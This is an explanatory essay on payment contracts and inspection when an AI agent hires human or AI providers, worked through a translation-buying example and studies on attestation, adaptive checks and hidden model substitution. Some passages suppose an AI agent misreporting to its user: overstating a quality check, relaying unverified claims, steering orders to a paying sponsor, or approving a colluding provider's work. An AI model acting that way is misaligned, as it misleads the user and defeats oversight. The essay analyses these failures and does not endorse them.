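Hardware attestation lets the buyer check which model the seller is running without inferring it from the answers. The seller runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that the seller can't secretly alter. The chip calculates a short code from the loaded software and model, then signs the code with a key from the manufacturer. The buyer compares this code with the one published for the genuine model.

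When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on a protected chip, output per second fell by 15.4% with one request at a time but by only 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy seller operates. The bigger obstacle is that the seller has to agree to use such a chip. The buyer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and needs proof that its own request ran on the protected chip. Even then, attestation proves only that the right model ran, not that its answer is correct.

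### Inspecting human work

None of these methods can show how a person did a job. Mira's agent can't ask a translator the same question 50 times and has no trusted copy of the translator to compare with, so it has to judge the finished translation.

Even a perfect check of one translation leaves doubt about which process the provider used. If half of all translators use the expert process and the rest use the cheap one, there is an 86% chance that a flawed translation came from the cheap process and a 31% chance that a sound one did. With four translations from the same provider, treating two or more flawed ones as evidence of the cheap process would catch 82% of the providers who used it and wrongly accuse about 5% of those who used the expert process. Mira won't order four manuals, but her deployer could pool results from many users.

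AI judges are far from perfect. In a 2023 test by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged which of two chatbot answers was better and agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Current models are much more capable, but agreeing with people's preferences is weak evidence that a judge can find an error such as a mistranslated voltage.

The more recent sponsored-flight experiments also give reason for caution, because Maier and colleagues' three AI classifiers gave different results for the same replies. The highest and lowest rates were 24 percentage points apart, so at least one of those two classifiers was wrong on 12% or more of the replies. Judging a technical translation is surely harder than working out which flight a reply recommends.

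Neither study gives an error rate for work like Mira's, so suppose her agent accepts 90% of sound translations and 30% of flawed ones. Of 100 translations, half from experts and half from cheap providers, 65 would be sound and 35 flawed. On average, the agent would accept 58.5 of the sound ones and 10.5 of the flawed ones, so about 15% of accepted translations would be flawed. If every provider used the cheap process, that share would rise to a third.

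The error rate could be higher when providers know how the agent checks their work. Before delivery, a provider could run its machine-generated draft through the AI model the agent uses and fix only what it flags. If that model also wrote the draft, it may fail to detect its own mistakes.

Legal review is even harder to check, because the worst fault may be a problem the lawyer never mentioned. To find it, the agent would have to review the contract too. If it could do that reliably, it wouldn't have needed the lawyer, except perhaps to have someone to hold responsible.

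The agent can check the work in stages. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a buyer who starts with a cheap, rough check and then decides whether to pay for a closer one by an AI judge or a person. For Mira's manual, software could first check that the translation includes every measurement and numbered warning. If it does, a French-speaking electrician could read just the warnings. How much checking is worth paying for depends on its price and on how much harm a mistake would do.

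### What the user finally sees

Mira will probably see none of this. Her AI agent may send her only a short message that the translation is finished and has passed a quality check. At the error rates above, that message would be wrong about one time in seven, and she would have no way to tell when it was wrong.

The agent that writes the message to the user also chose the translator and judged the work. Even an honest agent will leave out a mistake it didn't notice. Asking it "Are you sure?" may get the same judgement again. The agent may also pass on a provider's claim as though it had checked it. The deployer has little reason to make the message less reassuring, since a user who hears about doubts may ask for a refund.

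In a more useful message, the agent would separate what it had checked from what the provider had told it: "All 14 warnings are present and the measurements match. The provider says that a professional revised the text, but I couldn't confirm this. No electrician has read it." Mira still couldn't tell whether the translation was sound, but she would know what someone needed to check before she printed 5,000 copies.

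## Can payment terms make the provider deliver?

At a fixed price of $400, Mira gains nothing on average from cheap work. If she instead owed the $400 only when the translation was sound, she wouldn't need to know which process the translator used.

### A bonus for sound work

Suppose an inspector who never makes a mistake tells both sides, free of charge, whether the translation is sound. Mira pays a bonus *b* if it is and nothing if it isn't. The expert process then earns the provider 0.9*b* − $250 on average, and the cheap process earns it 0.4*b* − $50. The provider will choose the expert process if that pays at least as well, which requires:

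(0.9 − 0.4)*b* ≥ $200

The smallest bonus that works is $400. The provider is indifferent at that amount, but economists usually assume it does what the buyer prefers, since one more cent would give it a reason to. Mira's expected payment is 0.9 × $400 = $360. The provider keeps a rent of $110 above its cost, and she keeps $900 − $360 = $540.

The bonus has to rise as the cheap process improves. Suppose machine drafts get good enough that the cheap process succeeds 60% of the time. The expert process still creates more value after costs, $650 against $550. But the bonus now has to be $200 ÷ 0.3 = $667, so the expected payment is $600 and Mira keeps only $300. She would do better to buy the cheap process openly for $50 and keep $550, but the extra $100 of value from expert work would be lost. As machine translation improves, experts could therefore lose some jobs where their work still creates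 more value after costs.

### Where the rent comes from

The provider earns its $110 because the worst that can happen to it is not being paid. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, build this limited liability into the standard model by requiring that payments to the agent, here the provider, are never negative. This rules out simple but unrealistic solutions.

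In one such solution, the provider would pay Mira $110 before it starts and still collect $400 for a sound translation. The fee is the same whichever process the provider runs, so the provider still has just enough reason to choose the expert one. Its expected profit falls to zero, and Mira keeps the whole $650. A price of $290 for a sound translation and a $110 fine for a flawed one would have the same effect. Without a fee or a fine, Mira can only reward success, and a reward large enough to change the provider's choice is more than it needs to cover its costs.

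*The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) defends the assumption by arguing that the principal typically has "deeper pockets" than the agent. That fits an employer and a worker better than Mira and a translation agency, which may well have more money than she does. The agency could afford to risk $110, but it might still refuse, because a customer who can collect a fine has a reason to call a good translation flawed.

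### A plain share or a finely tuned bonus?

A sound translation is worth $1,000 to Mira, so her $400 bonus is a linear contract that pays the provider a fixed 40% of the value. When only two outcomes are possible, as here, the best contract is always linear.

With more possible outcomes, a buyer can sometimes do better than with a linear contract, which pays the provider a fixed share of the work's value. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, the work can be worth 0, 1 or 7 to the buyer. Moderate effort costs the provider 1 and is equally likely to produce a 1 or a 7. High effort costs 2 and produces a 7 with probability 5/6 and a 1 with probability 1/6. The best linear contract leaves the buyer with 3 on average. Paying 3 for a 7 and nothing for a 1 leaves her with 3.5 on average, because a 1 is more likely under moderate effort and withholding payment for it gives the provider a stronger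 reason to choose high effort.

Such contracts depend on exact knowledge of the provider's costs and odds of success. Even Mira's simple bonus has no margin for error. If the expert process cost $260 instead of $250, the provider would run the cheap process despite the $400 bonus, and Mira's expected gain would fall from $540 to 0.4 × ($1,000 − $400) = $240. A $450 bonus would cost her $45 more on average, but it would still work if the expert process cost up to $225 more than the cheap one.

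*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) shows that a linear contract gives the buyer the best guaranteed payoff when she knows the average value and cost of each thing the provider might do, but not how the results vary around that average. Such a contract falls far short of the ideal one only if the provider has many options and these differ enormously in both value and cost.

Most agency models assume that the buyer knows all of the provider's options. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that a linear contract again gives the best guarantee when she knows only some of them, a result Dütting and colleagues also describe. At a 40% share, Mira's provider can always earn $110 by running the expert process, so it will switch to a process she has never heard of only if that earns it at least as much. Its 40% must then come to at least $110, so her 60% comes to at least $165.

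That guarantee covers only what the inspector measures. A provider that pastes Mira's unpublished manual into a public translation site may still deliver a sound translation and collect the bonus.

### A hidden choice of model and effort

The model by Sreenivas and Larson shows how large a share a buyer should offer when the provider can hide both which AI model it runs and how many tokens it spends. The buyer sees the quality of the work, measured as the percentage of answers that are right, and pays the provider a share *α* of its value. Quality depends on the number of tokens *x*:

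quality = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*))

*M* is the highest quality the model can reach, and *k* measures how quickly quality approaches *M* as the model uses more tokens. Each token costs the provider *c*, in the same units as quality, so the provider's profit is *α* × quality − *cx*.

The first token does the most good. It raises quality by about *Mk*, and the provider receives *αMk* of that. If this is less than *c*, the provider won't spend any tokens at all. The share therefore has to exceed an activation threshold:

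*τ* = *c* ÷ (*Mk*)

Above the threshold, the provider adds tokens until the next one would cost as much as it earns. Solving for that point gives *x* = ln(*α*/*τ*) ÷ *k*, and a quality of *M*(1 − *τ*/*α*). The buyer keeps the rest of the value:

buyer's gain = (1 − *α*) × *M*(1 − *τ*/*α*)

A larger share gets her better work but leaves her with less of its value. For a given model, her gain is highest when *α* = √*τ*.

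Suppose a provider can run a weaker model with *M* = 60 and *τ* = 0.04, or a better one with *M* = 90 and *τ* = 0.09. The buyer would like to offer the provider a 20% share for the weaker model or 30% for the better one. But she can't see which model she gets, and at 30% the provider earns more with the weaker one. The provider switches to the better model only when its share reaches about 41.6%.

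| Arrangement | Provider's share | Model it runs | Quality | Buyer keeps | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best share for the weaker model | 20% | Weaker | 48.0 | 38.4 | 5.7 |
| A share too small to cause a switch | 30% | Weaker | 52.0 | 36.4 | 10.8 |
| The switching point | 41.6% | Better | 70.5 | 41.2 | 16.9 |
| The buyer can see and choose the model | 30% | Better | 63.0 | 44.1 | 9.1 |

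The buyer's best offer is a 41.6% share, which leaves her with 41.2 points, 2.9 fewer than if she could see the model. Her loss is part of the provider's rent. The two parties together gain 58.1 points, compared with 53.2 when she can see the model, because the larger share also leads the provider to use more tokens.

A single firm that did the work for itself would gain 62.4 points. The buyer could gain the same amount by giving the provider all of the value and charging it 62.4 points in advance, much like the $110 fee in Mira's case, but limited liability rules this out too.

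### How well does the formula fit real models?

Sreenivas and Larson measured the accuracy of six small open-weight models at different token budgets. Their curves fit the results closely after one adjustment, to account for a minimum number of tokens that the models had to use before they got anything right. On the mathematics test, this minimum ranged from under 200 tokens for the Llama models to about 1,000 for the DeepSeek models. The provider has to pay for these tokens before it earns anything, which can make a better model less attractive.

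In each of 2,000 rounds, the learning algorithm that played the provider received a random share and chose a model and a budget for 16 questions. The table compares its switching points on the mathematics test with the predicted ones.

| Weaker and better model | Predicted switching share | Learned switching share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 36.7% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B and 7B | 73.1% | 81.7% |
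| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 25.5% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | 41.9% | 38.8% |

In another pairing, the provider would not use the better model even if it received 100% of the value. The better model's startup tokens cost so much that the weaker model was the right choice for both sides. In a different pairing, the better model cost 50% more per token, but the provider preferred it whatever its share of the value because the model needed fewer tokens to do well.

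A second algorithm played the buyer for 3,000 rounds against a provider that had finished learning, and settled near the predicted best share. These results don't show what would happen at market prices, because Sreenivas and Larson set the better model's price themselves, and in most pairings they chose it so that a switch would occur. They also gave the provider's algorithm inputs with the same mathematical form as the theory's profit formula, which made the right answer easier to find.

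The results were rougher when larger language models made the provider's decisions. Three models, with between 31 and 70 billion parameters, were told to maximise profit and given a record of their last 20 decisions. All three picked the better model more often as the provider's share of the value rose, but they spent too few tokens. A share of the value may therefore influence an AI system that runs a provider's business, as long as the system is instructed to pursue profit.

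The model also assumes that checking quality is free. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed cost of checking wouldn't change the best share, since the buyer pays it whatever share she offers. But a high enough cost could make the purchase not worth making. In the example above, a check that cost more than 41.2 points would leave the buyer worse off than buying nothing.

### Inspecting only when it is worth it

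Payment terms can include the staged checking that Saig and colleagues study. An adaptive contract states in advance which results of the cheap first check, called the signal, will lead to a closer inspection and what the buyer will pay in each case.

This doesn't work for every purchase. In an example from Saig and colleagues, scaled here to dollars, good work costs the provider $100 and is worth $200 to the buyer, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The first signal is the same in both cases, so the buyer can't tell them apart without a full inspection, which costs $100. To get good work, she has to pay the provider $100 and the inspector $100, which uses up the $200. Trade could have created $100 of value, but neither side gets any of it. *Clause for Concern*, an earlier version of the same work by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, contrasts this with free inspection, where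 some linear contract guarantees the buyer at least the highest possible joint gain divided by the number of options the provider has. In Mira's case, that would be $650 ÷ 2 = $325.

Finding the best adaptive contract can also be very hard. Saig and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general, even if the buyer would accept a contract that is only within some fixed factor of the best one. In their proof, the provider has many possible shortcuts, and only certain inspections would expose each one. The buyer has to find the smallest set of inspections that covers every shortcut, a problem with no known fast solution. But the contract problem is not hard if the provider has only a few options, such as six models to choose from, or if the rough signal and the close inspection are independent and the buyer wants the provider's most expensive option.

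Saig and colleagues estimated the savings with data from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions on which people or other judges compare models' answers. The provider could secretly run GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. For the close inspection, which cost 30 cents, a person judged whether the answer beat one from GPT-4 Turbo. Saig and colleagues assumed a winning answer was worth $2.

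Under the best contract, the buyer pays 3 cents for any long answer without inspecting it. She inspects only the short answers, which make up about a ninth of GPT-4o's output, and pays 47 cents for each one that wins. This is enough to make the provider run GPT-4o. Inspection costs her about 3 cents per question instead of 30, and she keeps $1.00, which is 14% more than under the best fixed checking routine in the comparison. The provider receives about 5 cents on average for an answer that costs half a cent to produce, so most of the payment is rent.

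The 14% gain is uncertain. When Saig and colleagues resampled the questions, the adaptive contract did strictly better about 90% of the time, and the gain in those cases mostly ranged from 1.5% to 21%. The gain also depends on the assumed $2 value of an answer. The method helps most at intermediate values, because a nearly worthless answer isn't worth inspecting and a very valuable one always is. The models tested are also several generations old.

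Their other case study covers bug fixing, where the provider is supposed to run GPT-5. The provider has an incentive to substitute GPT-5 mini, which solved 60% of the tasks, compared with GPT-5's 65%, at about an eighth of the cost. The buyer runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. If tests are cheap, the buyer runs the extra ones under the best contract when both of the first two succeed, which happens about 42% of the time with GPT-5. If tests are more expensive, the buyer runs the extra ones only when both fail, which happens about 12% of the time. Above a certain price, the buyer never runs them. These figures come from a simulation based on each model's average success rate.

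In theory, Mira could spend even less by inspecting at random. She could promise to inspect one translation in 100 and to pay $40,000 if that one is sound. The provider's expected payment would still be $360, and the average cost of inspection would fall by 99%. Inspecting one in 1,000 and paying $400,000 would reduce the cost further, and she could continue this way indefinitely, so there is no best contract of this kind. No translator would take such an offer, and Mira couldn't honour it. Saig and colleagues therefore consider more realistic rules, for instance that an inspection can only reduce what the provider gets. They constructed an example to show that random inspection can still help under such rules, but it lowered the buyer's total cost by less than 5%.

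### When the buyer can leave at any time

People usually buy AI services by subscription or pay per use, and can stop whenever they like. Velasevic and colleagues show that contracts that work well for a fixed number of tasks can fail under these arrangements.

Paying for each success gives the provider no reason to use its better process if the buyer leaves after the first success. Suppose Mira sends back flawed translations until she gets a sound one, and then pays the bonus. To produce a sound translation, the provider spends an average of $250 ÷ 0.9 = $278 with the expert process, but only $50 ÷ 0.4 = $125 with the cheap one. It collects the same bonus either way, so it uses the cheap process however large the bonus is. A provider choosing between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would also use the cheaper model, because their costs differ much more than their success rates.

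This isn't always a bad result, although Velasevic and colleagues count it as a failure of the contract. If inspection really were free and Mira were in no hurry, repeated cheap attempts would produce a sound translation for $153 less. But she would wait through an average of 2.5 attempts instead of 1.1, and somebody would have to inspect every one.

For a fixed number of tasks, the cheapest contract pays only if all of them succeed. Suppose Mira's deployer orders four manuals and judges them together at the end. An expert gets all four right 66% of the time, and a provider using the cheap process does so less than 3% of the time. A payment of $1,524 for four sound manuals would just cover an expert's average cost of $1,000. The provider would earn no rent, whereas four separate bonuses would give it $440. But an honest expert would go unpaid a third of the time, which few freelancers could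 afford. This kind of contract also fails if the number of manuals isn't fixed and the deployer keeps ordering until one is flawed. The contract then always ends with a flawed manual, so the provider never gets paid and has no reason to do careful work.

Velasevic and colleagues' solution is to base the payment on a running comparison. After each task, the buyer updates a ratio *R*:

*R* = probability of these results with the cheap process ÷ probability with the expert process

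A sound translation multiplies *R* by 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44, and a flawed one multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6. Whenever and for whatever reason the buyer leaves, she pays a fixed sum if *R* is at most 1 and nothing if it is higher. A provider with one flawed translation is therefore paid if it also has three sound ones, but not if it has only two. The fixed sum must be large enough even if the buyer leaves at the least favourable time. For each possible rule for leaving, Velasevic and colleagues divide the extra cost of honest work by a measure, between 0 and 1, of how well the results distinguish the two processes. The required sum is the largest of these numbers.

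With a single translation, the measure is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the sum is $200 ÷ 0.5 = $400, the same as Mira's bonus. If the buyer might order up to four translations, the sum is at least $1,041. She would owe all of it even if she left after one sound translation, which is worth only $1,000 to her. This happens because the contract minimises the buyer's largest possible payment rather than her average payment. It suits a company that will use a service for months much better than somebody who may need it once.

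The buyer can make the terms more favourable to an honest provider by paying out at higher values of *R*, though this requires a larger sum. If she doesn't know what success rate a cheaper substitute would have, she can use a version that resembles a bet against the provider's promise. The provider promises an average score, and the auditor's stake grows when results fall below that average and shrinks when they exceed it. If the bet is the right size, this reproduces *R* exactly.

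Velasevic and colleagues tested the method with results from a public leaderboard of coding agents. A contract designed to stop a provider from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also removed the incentive to substitute any of the other Claude models listed. In an invented example, however, a contract that deterred one substitution failed to deter others, and making a substitute worse and more expensive didn't guarantee that the contract would deter its use.

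### What a bonus leaves unsolved

A bonus addresses hidden action but not hidden information. A provider that has no experts and can only run the cheap process also expects to earn $110 from Mira's offer (0.4 × $400 − $50). Mira can't exclude this provider by lowering the bonus without also losing the expert, because the expert needs at least $278 to cover its costs and the cheap provider needs only $125. The AI agent therefore still has to choose well even when payment depends entirely on results, since Mira keeps $540 on average with the expert but only $240 with the cheap provider.

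Somebody also has to decide whether the work is sound. Mira would save $400 by calling a good translation flawed, and the provider would always claim success, so they need an outside inspector or a test that both can run. Software often comes with such tests, but translation and legal advice rarely do. If the inspector makes mistakes, the size of the bonus would have to change.

Tests also change what providers work on. Dütting and colleagues describe this problem in exams and credit scoring, where people put effort into whatever the score rewards. If Mira's inspector checks only the safety warnings, a translator who knows this will translate the warnings carefully and machine-translate the rest. Mira would then pay the full bonus for a partly unreliable manual.

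Finally, the calculations treat a provider as indifferent to risk. An expert who works honestly for Mira still has a one-in-ten chance of spending $250 and receiving nothing. A large agency can average this out over many orders, but a freelancer may want a higher bonus or a guaranteed minimum. A guaranteed minimum adds to Mira's bill without improving the translation, because the provider receives the money regardless of which process they use.

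### Who can set such terms?

In all these models, the buyer writes the contract and the provider can only accept or refuse. But when most people buy AI services, the seller sets a price per token or a monthly fee, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. Velasevic and colleagues explicitly assume a client with enough bargaining power, or clients who combine to get it. Saig and colleagues have in mind organisations such as a large healthcare company, or sellers that adopt better terms to attract customers.

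Sellers have reasons to resist being paid by performance. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that the number of tokens an AI agent will use on a coding task is hard to predict, and that even simple problems can use a great many. A seller that received a fixed amount per success would bear the risk of a task using more tokens than expected. According to the paper, charging by consumption will therefore probably remain the most practical option until predictions improve. Competition may not change this either. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point out that early practices often become an industry's norm even when better ones exist, and say this is arguably true of AI pricing.

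A buyer that uses x402 pays before it gets the result, so it can't withhold payment if the result is bad. Even if it could, almost any inspection of a ten-cent query's result would cost more than the query.

AI agents might offer performance-based terms if they had the choice. Malenfant summarises a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models played the buyer and chose among several kinds of contract. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust. But an AI agent that buys at a posted price doesn't get to choose among contracts.

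Mira could perhaps persuade a freelancer to accept part of the fee only if the work is approved, though she would need to find an inspector they both trusted. Her deployer has more bargaining power. If it places thousands of translation orders a month, it can insist on paying agencies by results, spread the cost of inspectors over all its users, and compare each agency's record with what it promised. But it may not want to. On a flat subscription, the deployer would pay for the inspectors while its users received most of the benefit, and an agency that had to earn its fee through careful work would have less money left for commissions.

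## How do the losses at the two links combine?

A $400 bonus gets Mira an expert translation if a perfect inspector decides whether the provider has earned it. More likely, the AI agent that chose the provider will also inspect the translation, and it can make mistakes in both choosing and inspecting.

### An inspector that makes mistakes

Suppose the AI agent judges a finished translation correctly with probability *q*, whether the translation is sound or flawed. The provider collects the bonus *b* whenever the agent calls the work sound, either by recognising a sound translation or by missing the faults in a flawed one. With the expert process, the chance of a bonus is 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), or 0.1 + 0.8*q*. With the cheap process, it is 0.4*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), or 0.6 − 0.2*q*.

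Running the expert process therefore raises the provider's chance of a bonus by *q* − 0.5 and costs it an extra $200. The smallest bonus that works is:

*b* = $200 ÷ (*q* − 0.5) = $400 ÷ (2*q* − 1)

Multiplying this by the expert's chance of collecting it gives Mira's average payment:

average payment = $400 × (0.1 + 0.8*q*) ÷ (2*q* − 1)

| Agent's accuracy | Bonus | Average payment | Provider's rent | Mira keeps |
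|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400 | $360 | $110 | $540 |
| 95% | $444 | $382 | $132 | $518 |
| 90% | $500 | $410 | $160 | $490 |
| 80% | $667 | $493 | $243 | $407 |
| 75% | $800 | $560 | $310 | $340 |

At 80% accuracy the mistakes cost Mira $133, which goes to the provider as extra rent. No value is lost, because the provider still runs the expert process and 90% of the translations are still sound. This assumes that Mira uses the translations her agent rejects. She has reason to, since 69% of an expert's rejected translations would be sound, and throwing them away would cost her $180 per order on average. If a flawed manual could injure someone, she would want a second check before using a rejected translation.

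Below an accuracy of about 76%, the rent exceeds $300. Mira is then better off buying the cheap process openly for $50 and keeping $350, so the transfer to the provider becomes a residual loss of $300. The switch barely affects her, because she keeps about $350 whether accuracy is just above or just below 76%. The expert, however, loses an order that would have earned a rent of about $300.

### Adding a steered choice

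Models often recommend a sponsor when the deployer's prompt encourages it. Suppose Mira's agent is 80% accurate as an inspector, but a provider that has only the cheap process pays the deployer, so the agent sends it some of her orders. The provider accepts the same $667 bonus and collects it 44% of the time, or $293 on average. Mira gets $400 of value and keeps $107 after paying the bonus.

That is $300 less than she keeps with an expert. Both providers make the same $243 profit from her offer, so the whole difference in value falls on her. If the agent steers a share *s* of her orders, her average gain is:

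$407 − $300*s*

This drops below $350 once *s* passes about 19%. From then on, the expert contract isn't worth offering.

How much steering Mira can tolerate depends heavily on how accurate the inspection is. The expert contract would remain worthwhile until the agent steered 63% of her orders if inspection were perfect, but only until it steered 47% if inspection were 90% accurate. An auditor who examined each link separately could miss how the losses combine. Steering a quarter of the orders under perfect inspection would leave Mira with $465, and 80% accurate inspection without steering would leave her with $407. Both amounts are above $350, but that much steering combined with 80% accuracy would leave her with $332.

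Mira's loss, measured against the full $650, is the provider's rent plus $300*s*. The losses at the two links add up until they reach $300, the most she can lose because she can always fall back on the cheap process. The total value destroyed, by contrast, jumps when Mira gives up on the expert contract. Steering destroys about $57 per order just before that point, and the switch to the cheap process destroys $300 just after it.

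Inaccurate inspection also makes steering more profitable. A provider can pay a commission only out of its profit, which is $110 under perfect inspection and $243 at 80% accuracy. A slightly higher bonus would help, because an expert collects it more often than a cheap provider does. At $700, the expert would earn $268 on average and the cheap provider $258, so the expert could offer the deployer a larger commission. The increase would cost Mira about $25 per order, which is worth paying if it ends steering on more than about 8% of orders. But a higher bonus wouldn't help if the deployer owned the cheap provider.

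### When the inspector sides with the provider

So far the agent's verdicts have been honest, if sometimes wrong. Suppose instead that the deployer has its agent approve everything a certain provider delivers. The provider then uses the cheap process and collects $667 every time, so its profit rises from $243 to $617. The provider and the deployer can split the extra $373 per order. Mira pays $667 for a translation worth $400 on average.

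Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analysed this kind of coalition. In his example, a production engineer samples a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty to a principal, who can see only that the pieces arrived. If the principal can see every payment between the other two, she can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie, and tying the worker's pay to the engineer's report.

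If the worker can secretly pay the engineer, the report becomes worthless. The two gain by hiding faults and splitting the extra pay, and in this example no contract can make them report truthfully. The same thing happens without secrecy when the principal pays a contractor who later makes his own deal with a subcontractor. She may want to penalise faulty work, but the contractor and subcontractor will agree on terms that make it worthwhile to report no faults.

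Mira's flat subscription is like the engineer's fixed wage, because it gives the deployer little reason to approve bad work as long as no provider pays for approval. If one does, Mira should ignore the verdict and buy the cheap process, as she would with no inspector.

Tirole notes that a supervisor regains some value if the principal can eventually observe something related to the true quality. For the manual, this might be the number of electricians who report errors in the first six months, and part of the deployer's fee could depend on it. He also argues that long relationships make coalitions easier to sustain, which may be why organisations hire outside consultants and move officials between posts. On that reasoning, a different company should inspect the translation, and the inspector should change from time to time. As evidence that coalitions are common, Tirole cites the sociologist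 Michel Crozier, whose study of two French public bodies found that foremen usually sided with their workers and revealed little about their shops.

A worker can also pay a supervisor beforehand not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. An AI agent's check costs little, so bribes for a favorable verdict are a bigger worry than bribes to skip the check. According to *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 1998), the cost of colluding depends on the amount at stake, the accuracy of the supervision and the supervisor's risk aversion. One agreement between a deployer and a translation agency could cover thousands of orders, whereas a bribed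 foreman has to be careful with each worker.

### When a chain of contracts loses nothing

Contracting through a middle party doesn't always leave a principal worse off than contracting with everyone directly. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that enough monitoring and the right order of contracting can eliminate the extra incentive problems. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, surveys this research, most of which concerns a main contractor who does part of the work and hires a subcontractor for the rest. Each contractor knows its own costs, which the principal doesn't know.

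In such a chain, the contractor keeps too much of the work for itself because it earns rent on whatever it produces. Rents also accumulate, since the subcontractor earns one because it knows its own costs, and the contractor adds a markup because it knows what the subcontractor charged.

Three conditions together remove both problems. The principal must be able to see what the contractor pays the subcontractor, or how they divided the work, so that she can subsidise subcontracting until they divide it properly. She must sign with the contractor before it deals with the subcontractor. The contractor must be risk-neutral and able to pay in advance, so that she can charge it up front for the rent it expects to earn. Melumad and colleagues show that these conditions are generally necessary as well as sufficient.

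| Condition | Does the AI agent meet it? | Does the deployer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The principal can see the price or division of the work | Yes, if she gets a full record of quotes and payments | Only in part, because commissions can stay hidden |
| The principal contracts before the middle party deals with providers | Usually, since it contacts them after it gets the request | No, if it agreed commissions with them earlier |
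| The middle party can bear risk and pay in advance | No, it has no wealth | Probably, but one user can't make it pay |

Strictly, only the deployer can meet conditions about contracts. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, doubt that current AI agents can genuinely agree to anything.

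Competition might have some of the same effect as the advance payment. If each user brings in $20 a year in commissions, rival deployers may cut their annual subscription prices by about $20 to attract users. This would return the rent to users, but the agent would still hire the wrong translator.

These results also assume that the middle party and the provider don't collude. Mookherjee points out that a subsidy for subcontracting tempts them to exaggerate how much they subcontracted and share the proceeds. When a principal can't prevent side deals, she may lose little by allowing them openly. He describes a model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström in which two workers choose how hard to work and one can see the other's effort. In a wide range of cases, the principal does as well by paying one worker and letting that worker pay the other as she could by paying both. For Mira, this would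 mean paying the deployer for a sound translation and letting it pay the translator. She would then need an inspector who didn't work for the deployer.

Adding links needn't increase the losses. Miller and Yang (2015), in *Optimal Dynamic Contracts for a Large-Scale Principal-Agent Hierarchy*, study a chain of any length in which each player sees only the output of the one directly below. The player at the top can still design pay that leads everyone to make the effort she wants, because the output she sees includes the contributions of all the players beneath her. The model assumes that everyone is risk-neutral about their pay and that the top player can see the output, even if luck affects it. If Mira can't tell a sound translation from a flawed one, the second assumption doesn't hold, however short the chain is.

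### What a middleman costs when providers hide their costs

*Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the loss from using a middleman. It models a client who hires workers through a platform such as Upwork. The client pays the platform according to the result, and the platform chooses a worker, pays them and keeps the difference. Like Mira's deployer, the platform doesn't care about the work itself.

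In one of their examples, scaled here to dollars, a task is worth $400 to the client if it succeeds, and any worker succeeds half the time, so hiring one is worth $200 on average. Two workers are available, and each one's cost is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100. A client who dealt with them directly could hold an auction in which the lower bidder wins and is paid the other's bid. She would pay $67 on average and keep $133.

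Suppose she instead gives the platform a share *α* of the value. The platform faces a trade-off when it sets the most it will pay. A lower limit means a better margin but a greater risk of finding nobody. Its best choice is to turn away any worker whose cost is above *α* × $100, which leaves the client with:

$200 × (1 − *α*) × [1 − (1 − *α*)²]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one worker is cheap enough. The client does best with a share of about 42%, which leaves her $77, 42% less than if she had hired directly. A third of the time the platform hires nobody, although either worker would have been worth hiring. Her loss therefore comes partly from the platform's profit and partly from work that never gets done.

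More competition between workers shrinks the loss. With *n* workers, the same calculation shows that the client keeps a fraction (*n* + 1)^(−1/*n*) of what she would get by hiring directly, which is 58% with two workers, 79% with ten and 95% with a hundred. Bai and colleagues prove that the loss disappears in large markets for any distribution of costs that meets a standard condition, which roughly rules out long tails. In small markets under the same condition, the client keeps between 33% and 37% in the worst case.

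An AI agent can provide this competition only if it compares the translators. The agents in *Magentic Marketplace* tended to take the first proposal instead. The model also assumes that everyone knows how likely each worker is to succeed. But Mira doesn't know which translators are experts, so the middleman's markup is only part of her problem.

### Why success rates don't simply multiply

Multiplying the success rates of a chain's links gives a quick estimate of its reliability. If the agent handles 90% of orders properly and the provider handles 90% properly, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. This is correct only if the failures are independent. The share of orders that go well is 90% if both parties fail on the same difficult manuals, and 80% if they never fail on the same one.

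Shared failures raise the success rate here because both steps have to go right, and two failures on the same order spoil one order instead of two. They lower the success rate when one step is supposed to catch another's mistakes. A second check that would normally find 80% of flawed translations may find hardly any if it tends to miss the kinds of errors the translator makes.

In Mira's purchase, shared blind spots also change the provider's incentives. Suppose the agent still judges sound translations, and the expert's flawed ones, with 80% accuracy. But the cheap provider produces its drafts with the same language model that the agent uses for checking, so the agent misses a larger share *m* of the flaws in those. The cheap process now earns a bonus with probability 0.32 + 0.6*m*, and the expert process still earns one with probability 0.74. The bonus needed becomes:

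*b* = $200 ÷ (0.42 − 0.6*m*)

| Flawed machine drafts the agent misses | Bonus needed | Mira keeps with expert work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $667 | $407 |
| 25% | $741 | $352 |
| 30% | $833 | $283 |
| 70% or more | No bonus works | – |

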